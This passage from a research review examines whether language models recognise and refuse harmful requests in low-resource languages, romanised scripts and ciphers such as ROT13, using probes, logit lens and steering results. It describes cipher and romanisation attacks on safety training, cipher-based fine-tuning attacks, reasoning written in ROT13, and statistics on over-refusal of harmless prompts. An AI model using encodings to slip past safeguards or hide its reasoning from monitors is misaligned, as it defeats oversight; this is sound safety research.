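| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the probe's score fell from easy to hard negatives by an average of 0.017 in the three high-resource languages, 0.042 in the three mid-resource ones and 0.276 in the three low-resource ones. Aya showed nearly the same pattern, with a low-resource drop of 0.251. For Amharic in Qwen, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that the near-perfect results with easy negatives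 hid this.

If the scores followed the bell curves in the opening example, the hard AUROC of 0.786 for Swahili would correspond to a gap of 1.12 standard deviations between the averages. With a cut-off low enough to refuse 93% of the harmful prompts, the model would also refuse 65% of the harmless ones that resemble them. In Amharic, it would refuse 90% of those harmless prompts. Recalibration can't fix this, because the scores overlap too much for any cut-off to separate the two groups.

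### What else differed between the two conditions?

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 XSTest prompts in their harmful group as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts, then made small edits to create 200 clearly unsafe contrasts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Balani and Panda put the 200 contrasts in the harmful group and the 250 safe prompts in the harmless one, so only their description appears to be wrong. Swapping the labels throughout would not have changed the AUROC, because they trained and tested each probe with the same labels.

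A more serious problem is that other things changed along with the harmless prompts. The harmful prompts went from AdvBench instructions to XSTest questions, and the text used to train the probe changed too. Balani and Panda also used a different layer for each condition, choosing the one that worked best in English. In Qwen this was layer 13 of 28 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones.

By layer 23, the model may be turning internal states shared across languages into words of a particular language, so an English-trained probe could transfer poorly there for reasons unrelated to harm. In Aya, the hard condition used layer 20 of 32 and gave similar results, so a late layer is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Testing both conditions at the same layers, with the same harmful prompts, would show how much of the drop comes from the harmless prompts.

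Poor translation is another possible cause. Balani and Panda checked for it by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters two texts share. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but their drops in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. Across the nine languages, resource level still predicted the drop after they controlled for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.70 in both models.

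This control may miss a problem specific to XSTest. Röttger and colleagues based 50 of the 250 safe prompts on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as killing time. A literal translation of "kill time" could make no sense in a language that lacks the idiom, yet translating it back would restore the English phrase and give a high chrF score. The other 200 safe prompts, such as questions about definitions or historical events, should translate more reliably. Results by prompt type would show whether the idioms account for much of the drop.

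Balani and Panda also measured tokeniser fertility, in tokens per word of the English original. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Resource level was no longer a significant predictor after controlling for translation quality and fertility, but neither was fertility after controlling for the other two. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects. Hindi is an exception in Qwen. Its fertility was slightly higher than Amharic's (5.34 against 5.16), but its drop was much smaller (0.069 against 0.416).

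A probe trained on English may fail on Amharic even when the model separates harmful from harmless Amharic prompts, because the model may do so along a different direction. Schwarz found a similar case in English, where probes trained on easy negatives did poorly on matched pairs, but training on the pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. For other languages, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used matched harmless prompts and found that harm was still detectable in mid-resource languages, but that detection was close to chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

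Information about harm along another direction would be of limited use to a refusal mechanism that depends on the direction shared across languages. Poor transfer of a probe from English may therefore matter for explaining refusals, even if a probe trained on the other language works.

### Sorting the failures

Balani and Panda disagree with Aziz and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, because they test the model's internal states for different distinctions. A model needs only a rough sense of the topic to distinguish a blunt request for help with a crime from a request for a recipe, but it must work out how the words combine to distinguish "kill a person" from "kill a Python process". In Swahili, a model may manage the rough distinction and often fail at the finer one.

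Failure to act on the harm best explains why Gemma answers blunt requests. Its internal states separated harmful prompts from everyday ones, and combining a classifier with steering raised refusals to 91% without greatly increasing refusals of harmless prompts. Failure to act also explains part of the gap in Llama, once the cut-off is adjusted for language. Neither result shows how the repaired models would treat harmless requests that contain alarming words, and Balani and Panda's results give reason to expect many false refusals.

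Qwen2.5-7B's failure to refuse in Amharic looks more like missed harm. Both studies tested this combination and found it the weakest or close to it. The model rarely refused harmful or harmless prompts, and at about the same rate. An English probe could hardly separate the hard cases, and even after correct classification and steering, the model still answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B are similar. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily, and adding the English refusal direction cut compliance only by about half. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which may partly explain the pattern.

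A model that misses the harm in a prompt may still refuse it. If it can't tell XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, it could answer both or refuse both, depending on its threshold for refusing. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, so their results alone can't explain why models refuse less in low-resource languages. The results do suggest that making a model refuse more harmful prompts in those languages would also make it refuse more harmless ones than it would in high-resource languages.

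Newer models that answer almost no harmful prompts differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models in up to 60 languages, using harmful and harmless prompts built from the same templates, so that many differed in only a few words. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both answered 0.5% or less of the translated harmful prompts. But Qwen3.5 refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts in one test set and 17.0% in another, while GPT-OSS refused 31.8% and 45.1%. These rates may overstate wrongful refusals, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" prompt was harmless only 65% of the time. Still, GPT-OSS seems to answer so few harmful prompts partly because it has a low threshold for refusing, whereas Qwen3.5 must be distinguishing many of the similar prompts.

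## Does changing the script change what the model sees?

Comparing English with Hindi changes both the language and the script. But many people also write Hindi in Latin letters, so researchers can change only the script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity and found that 702 of the 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters.

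The Hindi word for "door" is usually written in Devanagari, as दरवाजा, but it can also be written in Latin letters, as "darwaza". Llama-2's tokeniser gives each Devanagari character its own token (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026, *The Latin Substrate*), so दरवाजा becomes six tokens. The Latin version might become "dar", "wa" and "za" (a made-up split). The two versions share no tokens, so the model starts from unrelated vectors and can bring them together in later layers only through what it learned in training.

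Researchers have long used transliteration, or rewriting text in another script, to help models with languages that have little training text. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026) surveys this work. Putting related languages into one script gives them shared tokens, which can act as anchors. An older multilingual model handled Uyghur better in Latin letters, where it resembles Turkish. But romanising Mingrelian made results worse, because it removed the link to Georgian, which is written in Mingrelian's usual script. The benefit therefore depends on which familiar text the new spelling resembles.

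Romanisation can also cut the number of tokens per word by a factor of two to four, but fewer tokens don't guarantee better results. In *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), romanised Bangla took fewer tokens overall, yet native script did better in all 19 combinations of model and set-up. Romanisation can lose information too. For example, many Chinese characters with different meanings have the same spelling in Latin letters.

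### Latin spellings in the last layers

In the three-stage account, late layers turn concepts into words of the output language. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested in *RomanLens* whether a Latin spelling appears during this step. They applied the logit lens to Gemma 2, Llama-2 and Mistral models that were translating words, repeating them or filling in missing ones. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" into Hindi, pieces of the Latin spelling "darwaza", such as "w" and "aza", appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari characters did.

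To measure this, they counted how often a piece of the romanised word had a probability above 0.1 in each of the last ten layers. They found such pieces in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. The pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word in most languages, and in up to about 20% at the last token. Most words therefore showed no clear Latin-script stage at any given layer. Some matches may be coincidences, because a single letter could count as a match.

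Saji and colleagues suggest that Chinese differs because its characters don't spell out sounds and because training data contains so much Chinese text. Word length may also matter, because their test words came from a list that Wendler and colleagues built around one-token Chinese answers, and in the other languages the effect was almost absent at a word's first token.

When Gemma 2 9B translated into Malayalam or Tamil, the target word appeared in the logit lens one or two layers earlier if the model had to write it in Latin letters rather than native script. This fits the idea that native script needs an extra conversion near the final layer.

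Saji and colleagues also tested whether the model represents a Hindi word as the same concept in both scripts. Using the patching method of Dumas and colleagues, they copied the word's state from a Hindi-to-Italian prompt into a prompt for translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. The model then wrote the Italian translation of the Hindi word, and its probability at each layer was nearly the same whether the Hindi had been in Devanagari or Latin letters. This suggests that दरवाजा and "darwaza" give later layers the same concept of a door. But the test used simple words, and each prompt contained five worked examples that made the task clear.

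### How a model chooses the script of its reply

Gurgurov and colleagues extended the logit-lens test to transliteration. They had models rewrite Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script, and Latin spellings appeared in the late layers for all five. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of "kaduva" came first, although neither the word nor the answer was in Latin letters. The researchers then used interventions to test whether the model uses these Latin spellings.

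The researchers first compared 900 sentences in native script and in Latin letters, for both Hindi and Arabic. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the script rose from near chance in the early layers to near-perfect in the late ones. The low early accuracy is odd because the two versions start from different tokens, so they should be easy to tell apart even in the early layers. In the Aya models, the probe was accurate in most layers. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, but the different tokens could also explain it.

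For each layer, they then computed a script direction by subtracting the average state for native script from the average for Latin letters. Adding these directions pushes the model towards Latin letters, and subtracting them does the opposite. At moderate strength, this switched the script of most replies in either direction, though less reliably to Latin letters. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the steered Llama-3.1-8B gave sensible tips in Hindi written in Latin letters.

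Adding a direction averaged over Hindi and Arabic also usually switched replies in other scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, to Latin letters. Subtracting it from languages that use the Latin alphabet had less uniform results. Polish sometimes shifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The direction therefore seems to separate Latin from other scripts, while other parts of the model's internal state influence which non-Latin script appears.

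To find where the model makes this choice, the researchers patched individual attention heads. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work separately. The researchers copied one head's output between runs on the native and romanised versions of a prompt and measured the change in

script margin = log(P_native / P_Latin),

where each P is the total probability of next tokens that begin in that script. If a patch raises P_native from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers P_Latin from 0.8 to 0.4, the margin goes from −1.39 to 0.41, a rise of 1.79.

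In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads between layers 20 and 30 could raise the margin by up to about 2 when copied from the native-script run. Copying in the opposite direction had effects of at most about 0.3, and no head stood out. The researchers then changed the strongest heads together while the model answered 70 new Hindi prompts. The table shows how often the reply switched script.

| Change to the heads | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
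| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch the top five, first token only | 36% | 4% |
| Patch the top five, every token | 100% | 77% |
| Set the top ten to zero | 0% | 20% |

Patching five random heads never switched the script. Patching heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script for most of five other languages, including Russian and Japanese. The results were weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because the larger model uses more heads to control the script.

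From this asymmetry, Gurgurov and colleagues propose that Latin script fills a broad region of the space of internal states, while each other script forms a compact cluster. On this account, writing Devanagari requires a specific change towards its cluster, whereas many different changes can lead to Latin letters. The interventions support the idea that Latin is the default output script in these models. The proposed difference in spread is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the interventions and did not measure how widely each script's states spread. A small set of heads could in principle lead to a large region.

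In one example, changing the script of the model's reply did not fix its understanding of the request. Given a Marathi request for a short story, written in Devanagari, Llama-3.1-8B began one about a bird in a tree. When the same request was written in Latin letters, the model replied in Hindi about a dish with five or six ingredients. It had probably mistaken "gosht", the Marathi word for "story" as spelled in the request, for the Hindi word for "meat". Patching the attention heads changed the reply's script to Devanagari, but the reply was still not a story.

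### How much do the scripts share?

Serbian is a convenient test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and the text converts almost letter by letter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare how five Gemma 3 models represent 30 sentences in each script. The two versions of a sentence had no tokens in common, but on average 58% of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was 28% for unrelated sentences in different scripts, and about 54% for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script.

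The overlap for the same sentence increased with model size, from 50% in the smallest model (270 million weights) to 65% in the largest (27 billion). For unrelated sentences, it fell from about 42% to about 21%.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to find the opposite. They identified the neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, first using text in its native script and then using romanised text. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the two sets typically overlapped by less than 30%, and the romanised set shared almost no units with English. The separation persisted even in models with 8 and 9 billion weights that could translate romanised text fairly well.

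Both findings can be true because the researchers counted different things. A feature that responds to doors in every language would count towards the overlap Karne measured, but Verma and colleagues would exclude it because it doesn't single out a language. Their result shows that models have separate language-specific features for each script, but not how much meaning the scripts share. Serbian is also a favourable case for finding overlap, since both its scripts are common in everyday text. Verma and colleagues romanised their text with software, which may produce spellings that few people type.

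They suggest that script-specific processing could explain why safety behaviour changes with the script, but they did not test refusals.

### What happens to refusal?

Nawal and colleagues romanised Hindi and Chinese requests in the experiment where models decide whether to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The four commercial models fetched the page more often when the request was romanised. If unfamiliar characters were what weakened refusal outside English, they should have fetched it less often. Across seven languages, the number of bytes per character also did not predict how often these models fetched the page.

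In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to rate the safety of the same Bangla prompts in native script and in Latin letters. On average, the models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in native script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The change was under two percentage points in Gemma 4 31B but almost 39 in Command A+. When the models answered the prompts instead of rating them, the share of appropriate replies fell from 78.3% in native script to 68.0% in Latin letters. Command A+ still rarely complied with romanised harmful requests, but it also handled only 25% of merely offensive prompts appropriately, which suggests that it often failed to understand them.

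In the Minionese study of 18 languages, Ifebi and colleagues found that changing the script could greatly weaken refusal in three open models. Whether it did so depended more on a language's usual script than on how much training text the language has. They propose that the refusal mechanism remains intact, but that changing the script leaves the harm signal too weak to trigger it.

The study supports the behavioural finding better than the explanation. Its published probe results and measurements of internal geometry cover only ordinary translations, so they don't show what happens to the harm signal when the script changes. Ifebi and colleagues also describe the link between internal states and behaviour as correlational. All five languages in their lowest-resource group normally use the Latin alphabet, which makes it hard to separate the effect of script from that of scarce data.

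Ifebi and colleagues' definition of a successful attack is also too broad. They excluded incoherent replies but counted every other reply that wasn't a refusal, so a fluent answer about the wrong subject, such as the Marathi dish, would count as a success.

### Meaning that the model can recover but doesn't use

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave ten open models harmful requests in several written forms and sorted the replies by content. For Arabic, the average refusal rate fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Latin letters. Replies about something else replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 1.2% to 64.2%, while on-topic answers went from 5.6% to 5.0%. Hindi showed much the same pattern. Across all forms, only 1.0% of replies contained specific, usable harmful content.

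Bin Safi separately tested whether the models could understand the requests, because these figures suggest they couldn't. Each test gave the model a romanised Arabic or Hindi request and four similar English sentences, one of which had the same meaning. Bin Safi read the model's choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a refusal could not affect the result. The five models that could handle this format chose correctly 47.0–75.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each model's score was at least 15 points higher than the share of requests it had refused or answered on topic in ordinary use.

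The models could therefore recover more of the meaning than their replies reflected. How much more is uncertain, because the options supply the possible meanings and the model only has to match one. Models refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, compared with 8.1% of the rest.

Other results indicate that the refusal mechanism works across scripts when the model can recover the request's meaning. Across the ten models, those that engaged more with harmless romanised Arabic also refused harmful requests in that form more often, with a correlation of 0.96. In three Gemma models, Bin Safi removed the refusal direction found with Arabic-script prompts. This stopped between 45% and 100% of the refusals of romanised requests, while removing a random direction stopped none. Refusals also increased in most cases tested when models first rewrote a request in its usual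 form and then answered the rewritten version.

Khullar and colleagues found a similar gap between understanding and action with harmless text. The models they tested sorted medical messages by urgency and made more errors when the messages were romanised. On messages that an automated judge considered Qwen3-32B to have understood in both scripts, the model scored 74.8 out of 100 for the native-script versions and 70.9 for the romanised ones. The task doesn't involve refusal, so safety training alone can't explain the weaker link between understanding and action.

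The type of failure also varied by language. On a parallel set of medical prompts, Qwen3-32B had adequately understood the message in 92% of its errors on romanised Hindi, but in only 31% of its errors on romanised Telugu. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to account for the errors on all romanised text.

### Reconciling shared meaning with lost refusals

The experiments that found shared meaning used text that was easy to interpret. Saji and colleagues used simple words with worked examples, and Karne used clean sentences in a language with two common scripts. The refusal tests gave the model a whole request in a less familiar spelling, with no hint about how to read it. A model could therefore map "darwaza" to the concept of a door when examples show that the word is Hindi, but fail to understand a romanised sentence that comes without examples. If the model never fully forms the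 meaning of a harmful request during an ordinary reply, the harm signal will be weak too, as Ifebi and colleagues propose.

Larger models may close part of the gap. Gemma-3-27B, the largest that Bin Safi tested, refused 74% of the romanised Arabic requests, well above the average. It also gave the most on-topic answers, at 14%, so understanding romanised Arabic better seems to make a model both refuse more and comply more. Bin Safi did not test frontier models.

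As with low-resource languages, it remains unclear whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it without refusing. Researchers could test this by measuring how harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, written in both scripts, project onto the harmfulness direction. They would measure once while the model replies normally and once after it has rewritten the request in its usual script. If the harmful requests project differently from the harmless ones only after the rewriting, the model is failing to recover the meaning in time. If they already differ during the normal reply, the model recognises the harm but doesn't go on to refuse.

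## Do encoded requests reach the same internal states, and does refusal follow?

An encoding is a rule for rewriting text from another language. Unlike romanised Hindi, which is an unusual spelling of a language that hundreds of millions of people speak, an encoding has no speakers or words of its own. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "uryyb".

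A model learns what a Swahili word means from the many sentences that contain it. It can hardly learn "uryyb" (ROT13 for "hello") that way, because few web pages contain whole paragraphs of ROT13. The word's tokens, perhaps "ury" and "yb", mean nothing until the model applies the rule, which it must first learn in training. But unlike a vocabulary, the rule lets a model that has fully learned it decode words it has never seen in ROT13.

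### Two ways to decode

A model can decode a message inside its layers, so that its internal states reflect the plain text before it writes anything. It can also write out the plain text in a reasoning trace or reply, then process it as ordinary input.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) informally tested several models by sending them a ROT13 message that asked them to use the name Christopher if they understood it. DeepSeek decoded the message in its reasoning trace, converting it letter by letter and assembling the words before working out how to respond. GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro also addressed their replies to "Christopher", but their visible traces were too short to show how they had decoded the message.

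Decoding a request inside the layers is harder than writing out the decoded text. The model has to work out which letters each token contains, shift them and join the results across token boundaries within a fixed number of layers. When it writes the text out, it can spread this work over many runs, one for each new token.

If a model decodes an encoded request inside its layers, a harm signal can be present at the request's last token, where researchers often measure it. If the model instead decodes it in its written output, the states at that token may contain no sign of harm. The model could still refuse after reading its own decoded text, but a probe applied only to the request would miss the harm.

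*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn a new code from examples and use it without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers replaced many of the words in product reviews with unrelated ones, such as "apple" for "school", and had models label each review as positive or negative. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so the code was reversible. In the other, the replacement changed at random. With 20 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly in the reversible version and 64.7% in the random one. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%.

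Models did better with the reversible code in most combinations of model and task, but that doesn't prove they decoded it. If "today" always replaces "love", a model can learn that "today" signals a positive review without ever recovering "love". The logit lens showed that Llama's later layers came to predict the replacement words instead of the originals. Fang and colleagues call this evidence promising but weak, and the model could have just learned that those words keep appearing.

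### Familiar rules and plausible guesses

The models of 2023 were much better at decoding text whose letters had been shifted by 13 places than by 12, though decoding a shift of 12 is no more complicated. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to training data, since a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

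The wrong answer is fluent English, which points to a second influence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the plain text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A simplified way to describe this is that the model prefers the candidate with the highest value of

(fit with the encoded letters) × (probability of the text).

Suppose the model is unsure of the last letter of a word, and the evidence favours "sloe" over "slow" by three to one. If "slow" is 100 times more likely than "sloe" in that sentence, the model will still favour "slow" by about 33 to 1. In line with this, *CipherBank* (2025) found that models generally decoded familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than privacy-sensitive data with less predictable wording.

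When a model decodes a request by guessing plausible words, it may replace the one word that makes the request harmful, or add a harmful word that was not there. It then refuses or answers a request that the user never made, which complicates tests of refusal.

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested five models from 2024 on nine kinds of encoding and encryption. The prompts contained a worked example for each kind and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models could write out the decoding. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines three measures of accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.99 on the Caesar cipher (a fixed letter shift), 0.98 on Morse code and 0.96 on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. It scored 0.12 or less on the other six.

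Maskey and colleagues conclude that models decode only text encoded with methods that occur in their pretraining data. Their results fit this, but the methods also differed in ways other than familiarity. Modern encryption such as AES is designed to be unreadable without a key, however often web pages discuss it. Bacon's cipher uses a simple rule but multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight. The researchers also had to infer what the training data contained, because the models' developers don't publish it.

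By 2026, leading models could read common encodings with little difficulty. Some read Sweigart's ROT13 message, and the three commercial models in the control test described in the first section recovered nearly every Base64 message. Unknown codes remained much harder, at least for GPT-5.1, which stronger models have since replaced. *Rashid* (2026) gave it text in an unidentified language with an unknown letter substitution, along with example translations and some word meanings. Even when told to decipher the text before translating it, GPT-5.1 could not undo the substitution. The researchers note that suitable training, more data or more specific instructions might make this possible.

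### Harm becomes readable once the model learns the cipher

If an encoded request reaches the same internal states as its plain version, a probe trained on plain text should work on both. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested this before and after a model learned to read five ciphers.

They began by training probes to detect harmful conversations about biology in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main probe gives each token a score based on what the attention parts of all the layers produce there. It then averages the scores over every run of 16 tokens:

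conversation score = average of the eight highest 16-token averages.

The aim is to keep a single alarming word from deciding the result.

The researchers then encoded the test conversations. One cipher replaced letters with their standard computer codes, so that "hello" became "104_101_108_108_111". Others replaced letters according to a random mapping or rearranged them within words. For each cipher, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama on encoded chats and explanations of the rule, but they did not retrain the probe. The table shows the probe's AUROC on each cipher.

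| Cipher | Original Llama | Llama after learning the cipher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters as computer codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters as positions in a grid | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Random letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |
| Letters reordered within words | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |

The probe scored 0.999 on plain text. Three other kinds of probe showed the same pattern, scoring 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards.

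The toy model shows why this is evidence for a shared state. Its coordinates stand for surface form, topic and harm. A harmful English request has the state (5, 2, 3), and a harmless one on the same topic has (5, 2, −1). A language model that can't read the cipher might give both encoded versions roughly the state (−8, 0, 0), so the probe can't tell them apart. After learning the cipher, the model gives them (−8, 2, 3) and (−8, 2, −1), and a probe that reads the third coordinate works without change.

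The high scores suggest that fine-tuning connected the cipher to a representation of harm that Llama already had. If the model had instead stored the decoded meaning along new coordinates, it might have understood the messages just as well, but the old probe would have continued to fail. Whether an encoded request reaches the shared state therefore depends on the model's ability to read it, so the same text can register as harmful in one copy of Llama and not in another.

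Languages that Llama had learned in pretraining needed no such preparation. When He and colleagues trained the probe only on English conversations, it scored 0.999 on English and 0.997 on other languages.

### What the probe scores can't show

The probe scored slightly better than guessing on unread ciphers, but the model may not have partly decoded them, because text length can produce the same effect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unread or Unenforced?* using two content guards, which are separate models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. An ordinary significance test suggested that probes trained on plain text could detect harm in 17 of 19 encodings for one guard and 12 of 19 for the other. When the test accounted for length, the counts fell to 6 and 7 respectively. Harmful prompts differed in length from harmless ones, and the encodings preserved the difference.

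Length could therefore explain an AUROC of about 0.6 in Llama, but not the rise to 0.98, because the encoded conversations were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's ability to read one cipher, though. Running each copy of Llama on the four ciphers it had not learned would show whether the improvement depends on being able to read the particular cipher.

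The probes' scores also depend on the choice of harmless examples. One of the two biology test sets took its harmless conversations from everyday chats, so a probe might score well on it just by recognising the topic. All the probes did worse on harmless plain-text prompts that mentioned dangerous diseases or toxins, for example in crossword clues. The cipher results show that something closely related to harm becomes readable, but they don't show that the model can finely distinguish dangerous from legitimate requests in a cipher.

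### English behind ROT13

The logit lens can recover the words of an encoded message, rather than the single property that a probe detects. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning trace in ROT13 and its answer in English. They asked it 50 questions with two intermediate steps, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. In its trace, the model had to write "California" as "Pnyvsbeavn".

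Fang and Marks applied the logit lens while the model was writing these traces. In the middle-to-late layers, the most probable token often matched the English version of the word the model was about to complete in ROT13. The match was best around layer 58 of 80, close to the layers where English words appeared when Llama-2 translated French into Chinese.

They also reconstructed whole traces without the ROT13 rule. They collected the top word at each step, dropped repetitions and had a small language model turn the result into readable English. A larger model compared this text with the real reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 were much better than those from layer 40, and they improved further when only high-scoring words were kept.

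This result concerns how a model writes a cipher, whereas He and colleagues studied how it reads one. In both cases, the model connected the encoded text to states it already used for ordinary text. Fang and Marks compare their finding with the semantic hub that Wu and colleagues described for languages.

They also caution that this result may depend on how they trained the model. They used ROT13 versions of its own English reasoning and a method that makes limited changes to the weights, so the easiest solution may have been to keep the English states and add a conversion near the end. A model that developed a private code during other kinds of training might not keep its reasoning so close to English.

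### Why did another plain-text probe fail?

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) seems to contradict He and colleagues. When a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, a customer could teach the model a cipher that the company's filters can't read. The researchers therefore tested whether probes could detect harmful requests in copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had learned various ciphers.

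Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved the probes. The final probe detected 96.8% of harmful requests in a new letter substitution and 99.5% in a new family of ciphers, while a standard moderation filter caught almost none.

The results may conflict partly because the studies measured success differently. This study reports accuracy at a cut-off, while He and colleagues report AUROC. As with low-resource languages, a cipher that lowered every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged but could push harmful prompts below the cut-off.

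The studies also used different comparison groups. All the encoded test prompts in the fine-tuning study were harmful, so a probe could do well just by detecting that a prompt was encoded. That would also explain why including one family of ciphers in the training data helped so much. He et al. compared harmful and harmless conversations in the same cipher, so their result is better evidence that models use a shared representation of harm for ciphers and plain text.

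The same weakness affects another finding from the fine-tuning study. The researchers trained a probe, removed the direction it used and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that harm occupies a many-dimensional region instead of a single direction, which fits the variety of harmfulness directions Zhao and colleagues found. But some of the 100 directions may distinguish encoded text from ordinary text.

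### Does refusal follow the recovered meaning?

None of these probe results shows that a model will refuse an encoded request once it understands it. He et al. measured what a probe could detect but did not measure how the model replied. The fine-tuning study used models deliberately trained to answer harmful requests in ciphers. If its probes did detect harm, the signal can persist in a model that no longer refuses such requests, but this is weak evidence about a model that learned a cipher from ordinary web pages. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so any test on fine-tuned models would also have to check whether they still refuse harmful plain-text requests.

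Maskey and colleagues provide more direct evidence from models without special training on the ciphers. They asked the models to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions, and compared how often the output matched the original exactly. Averaged over four simple encodings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of exact matches was 0.71 for harmless texts and 0.46 for harmful instructions. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, with rates of 0.48 and 0.42.

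A failed exact match can be either a refusal or a decoding error. To help tell the two apart, the researchers also used BLEU to measure partial overlap with the original. A refusal scores close to zero on both measures, while an output with one wrong word fails the exact match but still overlaps with most of the original. Each table cell gives the score for harmless texts, then for harmful instructions.

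| Encoding | Claude, exact match | Claude, overlap | GPT-4o, exact match | GPT-4o, overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesar | 0.99 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Morse | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Atbash | 0.90 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 0.24 |

In Caesar and Morse, both of Claude's scores fall by about a third, as they would if it had refused to decode a third of the harmful instructions. In Atbash, the overlap falls by less than a tenth, so most of the failures were probably small errors. Claude could read all three encodings well but seems to have refused much less often in Atbash. GPT-4o's high overlap in Caesar and Morse suggests it hardly refused.

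Claude's refusals in Caesar and Morse must have depended partly on meaning, because it decoded nearly all the harmless texts in the same encodings. But the task was only to decode the instructions, and a model may reasonably decode a harmful request that it would refuse to carry out. These figures don't measure how often either model would have given a harmful answer.

The study also found that harm is much easier to recognise after a model has written out the plain text. With no extra check, GPT-4o exactly decoded 76% of the harmful instructions written in the Caesar cipher. Checking the encoded input with Llama Guard, a content guard, lowered this only to 73%, but checking the decoded output lowered it to 7% and left 91% of the harmless texts correctly decoded. Having GPT-4o check its own output worked nearly as well, leaving 10% of the harmful instructions and 94% of the harmless texts.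 GPT-4o could thus recognise harm in text it had just decoded, although it rarely refused unless told to check. Similarly, Bin Safi found that models usually refused romanised requests more often when they first rewrote them in their usual script.

This partly supports the mismatched generalisation explanation, which is that a model learns to read a form of text that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4o had the knowledge needed to recognise harm, but it didn't reliably refuse when it read an encoded request. These models are from 2024, though, and developers may since have included common encodings in safety training.

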